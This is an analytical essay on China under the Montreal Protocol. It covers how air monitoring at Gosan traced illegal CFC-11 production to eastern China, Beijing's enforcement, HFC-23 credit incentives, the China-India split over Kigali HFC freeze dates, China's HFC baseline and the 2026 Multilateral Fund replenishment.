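Finding out where a gas comes from requires stations closer to the source. The most useful one for China is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. It is 500 km north-east of Shanghai, and its winds come mainly from the north-west (Lunt et al., 2018, *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*). Instruments there have sampled the air about every two hours since 2008. When the wind has crossed a source, the reading jumps above the background level.

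Researchers feed weather records into a computer model to work out where each sample of air had been. They then look for the emissions that best explain all the jumps together:

$$y_t = \sum_r h_{t,r}\,x_r$$

The excess above background at time $t$ is $y_t$, the emissions of region $r$ are $x_r$, and each tonne from that region would raise the reading by $h_{t,r}$, given the winds. Suppose the air on one day had crossed only Shandong, and every thousand tonnes a year emitted there would raise the reading by 0.5 parts per trillion. An excess of 4 parts per trillion would then imply emissions of 8,000 tonnes a year. With thousands of readings under different winds, researchers can estimate emissions from many regions at once, but only from regions upwind of a station. The part of eastern China that Gosan covers well has about 35% of the country's people.

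Scientists call these estimates top-down. Bottom-up estimates start from reported production and assumptions about how fast products leak. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* compares the two for HCFC-141b, which the Fund was paying Chinese foam makers to give up. The top-down figures show China's emissions falling from 24,000 ± 5,000 tonnes in 2011 to 15,000 ± 2,000 in 2017. Some bottom-up studies had projected that emissions would keep rising until 2018 or the mid-2020s, as people threw away old foam products. So the air samples support China's claim that it was cutting this chemical, but they don't show what some of the foam makers were using instead.

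### The slowdown in the decline of CFC-11

World production of CFC-11 for uses that release it should have ended by 2010. After that, the only large source of emissions should have been the bank, which is the CFC-11 still inside old foam and equipment. Emissions should have fallen as the bank emptied.

In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen. After 2012 the gas's concentration in the air fell only about half as fast as before. They estimated emissions at 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes (about 25%) above the 2002–2012 average. The increase was small compared with the late-1980s peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year, but it was the first sustained increase in emissions of any of the three main CFCs since the treaty's controls began.

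A change in air circulation could have produced part of the same pattern. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 mainly in the stratosphere, so when less air circulates there, the concentration falls more slowly even if emissions don't rise. The team tested this by running three-dimensional models with the recorded weather, and found that circulation might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions.

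Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which no simulation with constant emissions reproduced. From 2013, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn, rose and fell together with other pollutants that the region emits in large amounts.

Old foam was an unlikely source. To explain the figures, the share of its CFC-11 leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. If demolished buildings were the cause, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, which used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions had fallen. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

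### What the foam makers said

In *Blowing It* (2018), the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), the campaign group that had followed the HCFC talks, named 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that used CFC-11 to blow insulating foam. Executives said this was common practice in the industry. Investigators had spoken to 21 companies, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018), so nearly all of them admitted using CFC-11. Laboratories later found the chemical in foam samples that some of the companies had supplied.

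Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports EIA's estimate that China emitted 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2017. The estimate is close to the rise NOAA measured, but it shouldn't count as strong confirmation because EIA relied on what a small number of companies said about their own use and their competitors'. The admissions and the foam samples are better evidence, because a company has no obvious reason to confess falsely to a crime.

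The companies used CFC-11 to save money. It was about $150 a tonne cheaper than HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, according to PlasticsToday. Some manufacturers told the New York Times that HCFC-141b had become scarce and expensive, Dialogue Earth reports. EIA blamed stricter fire and energy standards for buildings and the HCFC phase-out that began in 2013.

The World Bank had warned that cutting a chemical's production too fast could have this effect. The HCFC cuts that the Fund was paying for may therefore have helped create a market for the CFCs it had already paid China to give up.

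### Tracing the rise to eastern China

In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, used the regional method to locate the source, with readings from Gosan and from Hateruma, a Japanese island near Taiwan. The researchers' own article for Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, describes how the peaks at Gosan had grown and how the team used weather models to link them to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase.

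This figure is a minimum because the two stations receive little air from western China. The rest of the increase could have come from there, or from countries in Asia, Africa or South America with no station nearby.

Between 2011 and 2017, the return of CFC-11 did roughly seven times as much damage to the ozone layer as the fall in China's HCFC-141b emissions prevented. Annual HCFC-141b emissions fell by 9,000 tonnes over that period, but each tonne does only 11% as much harm as a tonne of CFC-11, so the fall equalled about 1,000 ODP tonnes a year. The extra CFC-11 came to 7,000 ODP tonnes a year. The periods and areas compared don't match exactly, and most of the companies that gave up HCFC-141b may have switched to legal alternatives.

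### China's response

China initially rejected EIA's report. At a meeting of the parties in July 2018, its delegate denounced the report as "baseless accusations" drawn from social media and other unreliable sources. Yang, who attended, says the delegation had followed up on 19 companies that EIA had identified. It had found no evidence against nine, was awaiting test results on one and was still investigating the other nine. The delegation treated the NOAA paper with more respect, though it suggested that scientists might warn a government privately before publishing.

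The government was already acting on EIA's information. That month, the environment ministry demolished two underground factories. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives China's own account and also describes a third factory that officials found the following year.

| Found | Place | Carbon tetrachloride (tonnes) | CFC-11 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
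| July 2018 | Behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning | 145 | None reported |
| July 2018 | Idle machinery plant in Henan | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| May 2019 | Idle workshop at a resin maker in Henan | About 70 | 13 |

Carbon tetrachloride is the main raw material for CFC-11. According to China's report, the Henan plant, one of the two sites found in 2018, held all 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, though accounts of the case often attribute that amount to both sites together.

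From August to October 2018 the ministry inspected 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them. It fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each. At a saving of $150 a tonne, a company would recover such a fine by using about 225 tonnes of CFC-11. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, 23 tonnes would cover the expected fine. In the summer of 2019 inspectors visited another 656 companies, tested 322 and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for a second test.

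By November 2018 China's tone had changed. It told the other parties that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting chemicals was "extremely weak". It also invited EIA to discuss enforcement in 2018 and to attend its International Ozone Day event in 2019. When Rigby's team published its results in 2019, however, the ministry disputed them, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

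Inspectors had lacked a quick way to test foam or the chemical mixtures used to make it, so the ministry also distributed portable detectors to the provinces, equipped six laboratories and drew up two testing standards. Producers of HCFC-22 funded a hotline that offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reporting illegal activity.

The ministry also targeted the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, as Hu Jianxin, an environmental scientist at Peking University, had urged. Only 16 companies in China produced it as a by-product, and their large plants were much easier to watch than thousands of foam makers. From June 2019 officials took turns supervising all 16 daily, and the ministry ordered the companies to install meters.

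Changes to the law took longer. In 2019 the ministry clarified that the offence of producing without a quota permit covered chemicals China had already phased out. The State Council amended the main regulation in 2024 to raise penalties substantially and add new offences.

### The fall in emissions

The extra emissions had disappeared by 2019. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined readings from NOAA and AGAGE and corrected for changes in the winds. Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma gave separate figures for eastern China. The table shows emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

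| Area | 2008–2012 | During the rise | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 5 | 69 ± 5 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 5 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | About 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

World CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 alone. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 levels also stopped rising and falling with those of other pollutants from Asia in 2019, although the other pollutants still rose and fell together. The pandemic can't explain the drop, because emissions fell before the end of 2019.

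Montzka and colleagues estimate that eastern China accounted for 60% ± 30% of the global decline in emissions since 2014–2017. The central estimate suggests that emissions also fell elsewhere, though the uncertainty range for eastern China's share extends to 90%.

They think enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017 probably caused the fall. The timing fits fairly well, except that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, both of which can leak from CFC-11 production, fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. Production was therefore probably declining in 2017 and 2018, but the national inspections began only in August 2018. Some producers may have stopped for other reasons, and the inspections then made it risky to start again.

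The ozone layer's recovery is still mostly on course. If production stays low, the illegal CFC-11 will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in buildings, because foam can hold the gas for decades. Eastern China may have had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 stored in foam and other products in 2019 than before 2013, and this will leak out for many years whatever the government does about new production.

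### Tonnes found and tonnes inferred

Officials found 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three factories, while the estimated excess from eastern China was 7,000 tonnes a year. The first figure is what the factories had in stock on the day of a raid and the second is a yearly flow, so their ratio, less than 1%, doesn't measure how much of the problem the government found. A factory that sold its output every week would never have much on site.

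A better comparison includes the raw material. The 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride at the three sites could have made about 220 tonnes of CFC-11. Adding the finished CFC-11 brings the total to about 264 tonnes, still only 4% of one year's extra emissions.

Production must also have exceeded emissions, because foam traps much of the gas. Industry estimates suggest that 4–10% escapes while a factory makes the chemical and 17–50% while a foam maker uses it. At those rates, 7,000 tonnes of emissions a year would require roughly 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes of production. If the 29.9 tonnes at the Henan plant were a week's output, producing that much would have taken 8 to 22 plants of that size running all year.

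Montzka and colleagues estimated global unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. All developing countries together had reported less than 50,000 tonnes a year at their peak in the late 1990s. Even the low estimate is hard to reconcile with three small workshops.

The inspectors may have missed most of the production, or most of the producers may have closed and removed their equipment before anyone arrived. The early fall in carbon tetrachloride makes early closure plausible for some producers. Foam makers in eastern China may also have used CFC-11 made elsewhere, but leaks of related chemicals suggest that at least part of the production was local. The atmospheric estimates make it hard to accept Yang's inference, from the small size of the three sites, that there was no widespread return to CFC production. It would take many sites of that size to match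 the estimates.

None of this shows that China failed to close the plants the Fund paid it to close. The three factories were new and hidden, and no evidence connects them with the companies that received compensation. The cuts in declared production were probably real, but illegal producers offset part of them for several years.

### Why the Fund's checks missed it

The Fund's yearly audit of Chinese production covers plants that hold quotas, and its inspections of users sample factories that converted with its money. Neither check covers illegal producers. A larger sample or a stricter auditor wouldn't have done much to find them, because the checks were designed to establish whether declared companies had kept their promises.

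Officials weren't looking for CFC-11 either. According to Yang, about 50 companies make China's ozone-depleting chemicals under strict quotas and frequent inspection, but inspecting the many small foam makers as closely would cost too much. The illegal CFC-11 reached the foam makers already blended into a liquid called "white agent", so inspectors had to test the blend to find it. Regulators had assumed that nobody would go back to a chemical China had given up in 2010, and they had neither the equipment nor suitable penalties.

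The treaty also doesn't count feedstock as production, so a company could lawfully make large amounts of carbon tetrachloride for that use outside the treaty's limits. Some of it could then go to an illegal CFC-11 plant without changing China's declared totals.

The discovery worried donors. At the July 2018 meeting, Japan said it might struggle to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing the chemical. The Ozone Secretariat records that the Executive Committee spent much of its later meetings on monitoring, verification and enforceable quotas. China had to send the committee progress reports. The threat of losing money may have encouraged China to act quickly. Concern for its reputation would have done the same, and we can't separate the two effects using the record.

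### Why nobody formally found China in breach

The treaty's formal cases usually start from a country's own figures. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, for example, includes a recent case against North Korea, which had reported producing and consuming more HCFCs than it was allowed.

China had been through this procedure before. UNEP's *Decision XVII/30* dealt with China's 2004 consumption of a minor group of CFCs. The parties asked China for a plan to return to compliance and warned it of possible consequences if it failed. But according to the Ozone Secretariat's text of the decision, they would treat China as a party in good standing and let it keep receiving aid as long as it was making progress.

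China's reports showed no breach of its CFC-11 limit because nobody had declared the illegal production. Limits on production apply to everyone in the country, including criminals, so in principle the illegal factories put China over its limit of zero. The size of the excess was hard to prove because the treaty limits production and consumption, while air measurements give emissions, and converting emissions to production depends on uncertain leak rates. Even the CFC-11 that officials seized might not count, because the treaty's definition of production excludes any amount destroyed by an approved method.

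The other parties also had little to gain from a formal case, because they wanted China to stop the production and it was already shutting factories and sending them reports. According to Yang, this response is why China was neither formally named as the source nor penalized. Handling the matter informally was a reasonable way to end the emissions, but it sets an awkward precedent. A country can face a formal finding for honestly reporting a small excess, yet may escape one for much larger hidden production if it acts when scientists notice.

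### Carbon credits for HFC-23

Foam makers are numerous and hard to find, but the HCFC-22 plants that emit HFC-23 as a by-product are few and large. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant can incinerate it at low cost, but the owner has no commercial reason to unless somebody pays or a law requires it.

From the mid-2000s, the payment came from the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty. Rich countries could buy credits for emissions cut in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-23 was then counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying it earned 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at €10 each.

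Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford, pointed out in 2007 that this price was almost unrelated to the cost of the cuts. He estimated that the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while paying plants directly to install and run the equipment would have cost less than €100 million. Producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, HCFC-22. At €10 per credit, a plant that made 3 tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 would have earned €351,000 in credits for each 100 tonnes of HCFC-22.

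This gave owners a reason to make more HFC-23. The scheme's designers foresaw this and limited both the amount of HCFC-22 that could earn credits and the share of by-product that counted. Lambert Schneider's 2011 analysis of the plants' monitoring data found that plants still adjusted their output to the rules. Some produced HCFC-22 up to the amount that qualified for credits, and two plants had a lower share of HFC-23 in periods when it couldn't earn credits. Yang cites this work as a case of companies making the gas in order to be paid to burn it.

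The Fund's method was better suited to the task. It pays only agreed incremental costs, which requires slow negotiation and checking, but it would have paid roughly what the incinerators cost. The carbon market offered every plant the same price per tonne, and the owners kept most of the difference between that price and their costs.

### After the credits ended

The European Union, the main buyer of HFC-23 credits, stopped accepting them in 2013. By the World Bank's figures, Chinese plants were releasing only 2.2% of their HFC-23 by 2016. Plants have been required to stop venting the gas since 15 September 2021, according to *China's work progress on HFC-23 emission control*, a presentation by FECO, the Chinese office that manages the Fund's projects. They must destroy the gas as far as practicable, record how much they make and destroy, and have storage or other facilities to avoid releases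 in an emergency.

Global air measurements don't support the reported reductions. Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the destruction reported by China and India, which together made 75% of the world's HCFC-22, should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead, emissions rose, reaching 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record at that time, with a warming effect equal to about 235 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

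Either the plants destroyed less than they reported, or someone was making undeclared HCFC-22 and venting the by-product. A world total doesn't show which happened, or in which country. But China is by far the largest producer, and a release rate close to 2% at its plants would be hard to reconcile with the measurements unless there was a large source elsewhere. The Bank's estimate of the climate benefit therefore deserves less confidence than its figures for plant closures, because inspectors can verify a closure in one visit, while an incinerator has to run every day.

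This dispute is unresolved. Yang writes that unexpected HFC-23 emissions detected since 2022 have again made China the main suspect. In 2024 the United States proposed a decision on the subject to the parties, China submitted its own draft, and the two countries agreed on a joint text. China reports that it destroys its HFC-23 and now bans releasing the gas, but only measurements near the plants can show whether the plants comply.

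### New monitoring stations

Tracing the CFC-11 emissions depended heavily on luck, because Gosan happens to be downwind of the provinces they came from. The same production in much of India, Africa or South America might have shown up in the world total without anyone being able to locate it. People outside the treaty's institutions discovered the problem, as one party complained in 2018.

The parties have since begun paying for monitoring themselves. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to test possible sites, and in November 2025 they discussed the results so far, according to a report by UNEP. At the Executive Committee's 98th meeting in 2026, the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three regional monitoring pilot projects. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) adds that the World Meteorological Organization will join the agencies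 that carry out the Fund's work. A further $1.8 million will help keep three stations running.

The $9.25 million is less than 1% of what the Fund has approved for China under its largest agreements. Scientific advisers had identified five priority regions: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and the southern half of South America. EIA (2026) urged the Committee to consider funding all five. The draft terms for the pilots require each host country to make its data openly available. Without this requirement, a government could withhold readings that embarrassed it.

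None of the five sites is in China. The Chinese government planned to start building its own stations in 2021 and to begin measurements in 2022. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two sites in Zhejiang province that were more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from eastern China. A national network could also cover the western provinces, which Gosan and Hateruma measure poorly. But the Fund's open-data terms would not apply to that network, so outsiders would have to rely on the Chinese government to publish the readings.

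## China and India compared: accepting limits on HFCs

China and India campaigned together for the Multilateral Fund in 1989 and kept coordinating their positions for most of the next 25 years. But in October 2016 they accepted different limits on HFCs, with China agreeing to a freeze in 2024 and India holding out for 2028. Both could apply to the same Fund, so money alone can't explain the difference.

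Yang investigated the split by attending the treaty's meetings from 2017 to 2019 and interviewing delegates, scientists, companies and campaigners. Yang also collected reports on HFCs by industry and research groups in both countries, and compared the freeze dates and timetables these groups wanted with those their government accepted. Yang took a closer match as a sign that the groups had more influence.

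The method has two weaknesses. The fieldwork began after the 2016 deal, so interviews about earlier years depend on memory. A close match can also mean that an industry asked for what it expected the government to decide. This is a particular risk in China, where the industry associations share buildings with government agencies.

### From joint opposition to separate deadlines

In 2009 Micronesia, a Pacific island state, proposed bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. China and India opposed this for four years, arguing that the Protocol had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases. China probably also had a financial reason, since its plants were earning carbon credits under the climate treaty for destroying HFC-23.

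China acted before India. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work towards phasing down HFCs, using "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". The announcement surprised Chinese companies and researchers. A scientist who had worked on China's ozone policy told Yang that they had known it was coming, but had not expected it "so soon and in such radical form".

The United States held similar talks with India three months later, but India agreed only to consider the idea. At the parties' next meeting, India's delegates said it was premature to discuss action before a joint US-Indian task force had finished its work. China had supported about half of India's interventions since 2009, but at that meeting it supported none.

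India's position changed after Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014. American negotiators linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate change, and in September India accepted that the ozone treaty could regulate HFCs. It made its own proposal the following April.

| Position | Baseline years | Freeze | Last cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's proposal, April 2015 | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 2050 |
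| India at Kigali, October 2016 | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 2047 |
| China at Kigali, October 2016 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 2045 |

India also asked richer countries to pay the full cost of converting its factories. The Fund still pays only incremental costs, but India did get a later deadline. The extra time was valuable because patents on HFO-1234yf, the main replacement for the HFC in car air conditioners, would start to expire between 2025 and 2029. A later deadline is a kind of side payment that costs donors nothing, although it allows more emissions in the meantime.

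Negotiators created the separate group for India and nine other countries only in the last hours of the talks. Indian companies and research groups had wanted something like it for years, because they thought China was too developed to deserve the same terms as India.

### Exports and political control

Yang's first explanation is that Chinese industry depended more on foreign customers than India's did. Ownership of refrigerators and air conditioners in China had levelled off in the cities by 2008 and in the countryside by 2012, so manufacturers turned to richer countries, which were moving away from HFCs. Chinese chemical companies partnered with foreign firms that held the patents on replacements. Indian producers, by contrast, expected their home market to grow by 10–12% a year. SRF, the largest of them, tripled its HFC capacity in 2014.

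The second explanation is that China's government was freer than India's to go beyond what its industry wanted. Chinese companies spoke mainly through their associations, and no environmental group took part directly in policy. The environment ministry consulted the associations but didn't have to follow their preferences. In India, companies and independent research groups argued in public, and the government settled on a date between those the industry and the campaigners wanted.

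The Chinese industry reports are the main evidence for this second explanation. In the scenario the home appliance industry considered most practical, HFCs would peak in 2027, and chemical producers preferred limits to start as late as India proposed. Yang concludes that three industries accounting for 84% of China's HFCs by value wanted a freeze in 2027–2029, or at least after 2024. None of the associations' reports estimated the cost of the limits, which Yang takes as a sign that the industry knew costs wouldn't sway the government.

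The government may not have gone as far beyond industry as this suggests. The commercial cooling association's most ambitious scenario, which it presented as the most China could manage, had HFCs peaking before 2024 and falling 10% by 2029. China accepted almost exactly these limits. So the government overrode industry's preferences, but it stayed within what at least one industry thought was feasible.

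Political control also can't explain why China changed its mind in 2013, since China had the same political system when it opposed limits. Political control explains how far the government could go once it wanted to. Export markets explain the timing better because they had changed, most visibly when the European Union banned HFC-134a from new car models in 2011.

India's reversal suggests that accepting limits may depend on whether a leader can commit the ministries to a deal, rather than on whether the country is a democracy. In 2014, India's industry still sold mainly at home, and its political system hadn't changed. But corruption scandals had weakened Modi's predecessor, Manmohan Singh, and the environment ministry didn't support the joint statement with the Americans. Modi centralized power and got an agreement within months.

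### Money, diplomacy and climate policy

The Fund may have helped both countries accept limits, even if it can't explain why they did so at different times. According to Yang, Indian companies and officials changed their minds mainly because they suspected that China would get ahead of them in markets, technology and financial assistance. If so, the Fund influenced India partly through competition with China, which a model with one payer and one recipient wouldn't predict.

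The treaty's trade restrictions probably mattered less than they had in 1991. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it doesn't start until 2033, so neither China nor India faced an early loss of supply. Chinese exporters were responding to importing countries' own rules.

American diplomacy explains the dates better, because both governments changed position soon after high-level talks with the United States. But the Americans approached both countries in 2013, and only China agreed that year. India changed its position once it had a stronger leader and the Americans had added the prospect of investment in electricity. We can't tell which of these two changes led to India's decision.

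China's climate policy is the clearest reason its government moved faster than industry wanted. A 2011 national plan aimed to reduce greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, including HFCs. In early 2013 the planning commission suggested that China's emissions might peak by 2025. Months before the agreement with Obama, it warned producers that it would no longer tolerate their refusal to discuss cutting HFCs. One of Yang's interviewees said that economic interests sometimes have to give way to politics.

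Most plausibly, China's leaders accepted limits because of climate policy and relations with the United States, and export markets made the decision cheaper for industry. The prospect of funding would have lowered the cost further, but China had that prospect throughout the four years it refused limits. In 1990, by contrast, China changed its position after the creation of the Fund.

### Acceptance and the rules that followed

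When China accepted the Kigali Amendment in June 2021, it gave up the easier terms of Article 5 for Hong Kong and Macao, which implies that it still claimed them for the mainland. The United States, which had pressed China and India to accept limits, did not ratify the amendment until October 2022.

The Chinese government controls HFC production through annual quotas. For 2025 it set an overall ceiling of 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the most the treaty allows. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that quotas for 11 individual HFCs came to 792,000 tonnes of gas, or 1.464 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is 21% below the ceiling.

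In April 2025 China's environment ministry and four other agencies issued a national plan for 2025–2030. IGSD's *China Issues National Plan to Strengthen the Management of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2025) lists the plan's main bans on products that use HFCs. The limits in the table apply to global warming potential (GWP), the warming a gas causes compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide.

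| From | What the plan bans |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Making refrigerators and freezers that use HFCs as refrigerants |
| 1 January 2029 | Making room air conditioners for sale in China with a GWP above 750 |
| 1 January 2029 | Making smaller unitary and ducted air conditioners with a GWP above 750 |
| 1 January 2029 | Making most other refrigeration equipment with a GWP above 2,500 |
| 1 July 2029 | Approving new air-conditioning systems for passenger cars with a GWP above 150 |

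The limit of 750 still allows HFC-32, which has a GWP of about 675, but rules out the older blend R-410A, at about 2,090. The limit for cars rules out HFC-134a. The treaty limits only total production and consumption, so these bans go beyond China's obligations. But the ban on room air conditioners covers only those for sale in China, so factories can still make models with higher-GWP refrigerants for export to countries that accept them.

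The plan also has softer measures. The government intends to show a refrigerant's GWP on energy labels, improve its statistics on HFC emissions, and study whether companies could earn credits in China's voluntary carbon market for reducing or destroying HFCs.

### A limit above actual output

China has met its first HFC limit easily. The table shows its reported production, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the limits calculated from its baseline. The production figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

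| Year or limit | Amount | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,212 | 65% |
| 2021 | 1,427 | 77% |
| 2022 | 1,581 | 85% |
| 2023 | 1,472 | 79% |
| 2024 | 1,530 | 83% |
| Limit from 2024 | 1,853 | 100% |
| Limit from 2029 | 1,667 | 90% |
| Limit from 2035 | 1,297 | 70% |

The Panel concluded that China's HFC producers would need no investment funding in 2027–2029 because their output was already below the 2029 limit. The Panel's text gives 2024 production as 70% of the baseline, but the figures in its table give 83%. The conclusion holds either way, though the margin below the limit is much smaller at 83%.

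Even in 2022, the highest year in the table, China produced 15% less than the freeze would later allow. If output stays at its 2024 level, no limit will require a cut until 2035, when production would have to fall by about 15%. Accepting a freeze four years before India has therefore been less of a burden on China than one might expect from the dates, though the freeze may still have prevented growth.

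The loose limit also makes official claims of success hard to interpret. Vice minister Xu Bijiu said in September 2026 that China had cut HFC production by more than 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with the baseline, and use by 759 million, according to Xinhua. The production figure must be a total over several years, since a cut that large in one year would have left output at less than half its 2024 level. It also measures how far China stayed below its allowance rather than how much its output fell. By this measure, China cut production by 271 million tonnes in 2022, the year its output was highest.

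### Whether China enlarged its baseline

Most of the gap between China's HFC production and its limit comes from the formula the parties agreed in 2016. The formula takes China's average production in 2020–2022, 1,407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and adds an allowance of 446 million for HCFCs. Without that allowance, China's 2024 production would have been 9% over the limit.

The rest comes from a 30% rise in production between 2020 and 2022, the baseline years. If production had stayed at the 2020 level, the baseline would have been about 1,658 million tonnes, and the 2029 limit about 1,492 million. China's 2024 output would then have been slightly above that limit, and the Panel might have had to budget for cutting it.

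China had a strong incentive to produce more in the baseline years. One extra tonne in any one of those years raised the baseline by a third of a tonne, which raises every later limit. That lets China produce about 5.5 more tonnes in total between 2024 and 2044. Companies would also have had an incentive to produce more if they expected the government to base their quotas on past output, so production could have risen without any official plan.

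The increase could also have innocent explanations. If the pandemic held down production in 2020, part of the increase was a recovery. In 2023 the parties adopted a decision on how the pandemic had affected some countries' HFC baselines. Replacing HCFCs with HFCs explains much less of the increase. China's HCFC production fell by only 951 ODP tonnes (equal to about 17,000 tonnes of HCFC-22) between 2020 and 2022, while its HFC production rose by 76,000 tonnes between 2021 and 2022 alone.

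Output after the baseline years is the best available test of whether producers were making HFCs mainly to enlarge the baseline. If they were, output should have dropped sharply in 2023. It fell by 7%, but was still 21% higher than in 2020. Even if the whole fall, 110 million tonnes, had been surplus production in 2022, it would have raised the baseline by only about 37 million tonnes, or 2%. Some companies may well have produced extra to secure larger quotas, but most of the increase remained after the incentive ended, so it probably came from real demand.

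India now has the same incentive, since its baseline years run from 2024 to 2026. Its reported production rose by 69% between 2021 and 2024, though it was still less than 5% of China's.

### Fund money for HFCs

China doesn't appear to have asked the Fund for money to prepare a national HFC plan by December 2025. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel counted 29 countries that could still make their first such request. It estimated costs for 28 of them but not for China, whose funding the Executive Committee would decide case by case. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The average was about $1.9 million per country.

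China's quotas and product bans therefore seem to have come before any grant for a national HFC plan. Some Chinese factories had, however, already used HCFC grants from the Fund to switch to HFC-32. In 2025 the Executive Committee also invited China to study, with the World Bank, a process for turning HFC-23 into other chemicals.

For 2027–2029, the Panel allowed $2 million for China and India together to prepare plans for reducing HFC production. Larger claims could follow, because the Committee has agreed that producers' lost profits, compensation for displaced workers, patents, and research into cheaper alternatives can qualify for funding.

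The Panel estimated in an earlier study that phasing out HFC production in China would cost 86 cents a kilogram. If the mix of gases stayed the same, cutting output from its 2024 level to the final limit in 2045 would remove about 545,000 tonnes a year, at a cost of roughly $470 million. This is only a rough guide, because the 86-cent figure comes from HCFC closures, whose price has been falling, and the estimate excludes costs for companies that use HFCs. But it shows why donors may care about China's status, even though China has asked for little so far.

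China can wait to apply because its production doesn't have to fall until 2035. The delay weakens any claim that it needs the Fund's help to meet the first two limits.

### The 2026 replenishment

Donors' willingness to pay was already in doubt when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026 to agree on the Fund's next budget. In May, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.282–1.755 billion for 2027–2029, with HFCs accounting for more than half. By November the estimate had fallen to $1.230–1.692 billion.

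The disagreement was partly about method. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental talks, reports in its *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) that Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for estimates based on countries' actual consumption. The Panel replied that it had been instructed to measure cuts from the baseline. The American delegation called the scenarios "maximalist".

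The donors had a reasonable point, because a country whose consumption is far below its baseline doesn't need money to remove gas it isn't using. The Panel had also treated the HCFC part of the baseline as consumption for servicing and calculated funding for it, although the negotiators had added that part as an allowance. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon argued instead that the Fund's budget should match the needs the Panel had identified.

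The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The agreed $695 million was 57% of the lowest estimate and 41% of the highest. The $360 million of new money was 32% less than donors agreed to give for 2024–2026.

The carry-over of $335 million, more than a third of the 2024–2026 budget, was part of the argument. Australia and the United States had said in July that the last round of funding far exceeded what developing countries needed. But money can also go unspent because countries are slow to prepare projects, so a carry-over doesn't prove that the need was small.

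The budget leaves little money for new HFC plans. If the Fund paid the Panel's lowest estimate for HCFCs, $451 million, and the $129 million for running costs and national ozone offices, it would have $115 million left. Plans already approved would take $47 million of that. The Panel's lowest estimate for HFCs was $702 million.

The pressure on funding will continue after 2029. The estimates reported by allAfrica put the need at $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600–700 million for 2033–2035. Much of the need depends on China and India. Countries without an approved HFC plan, including these two, account for $1.9 billion of the roughly $2.2 billion that the Panel expects HFC consumption plans to require between 2027 and 2035.

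### The dispute over paying China

Donors have grown less willing to pay China in particular. Two signs are Japan's 2018 warning over the illegal CFC-11 and the Executive Committee's decision to approve less than a third of what China requested for the second stage of its HCFC production plan.

The strongest objection came from the US Senate. When it approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27, it declared in its resolution that China is not a developing country and required the secretary of state to propose removing China from the treaty's list of such countries. Four years later, China was still on the list, with Article 5 status.

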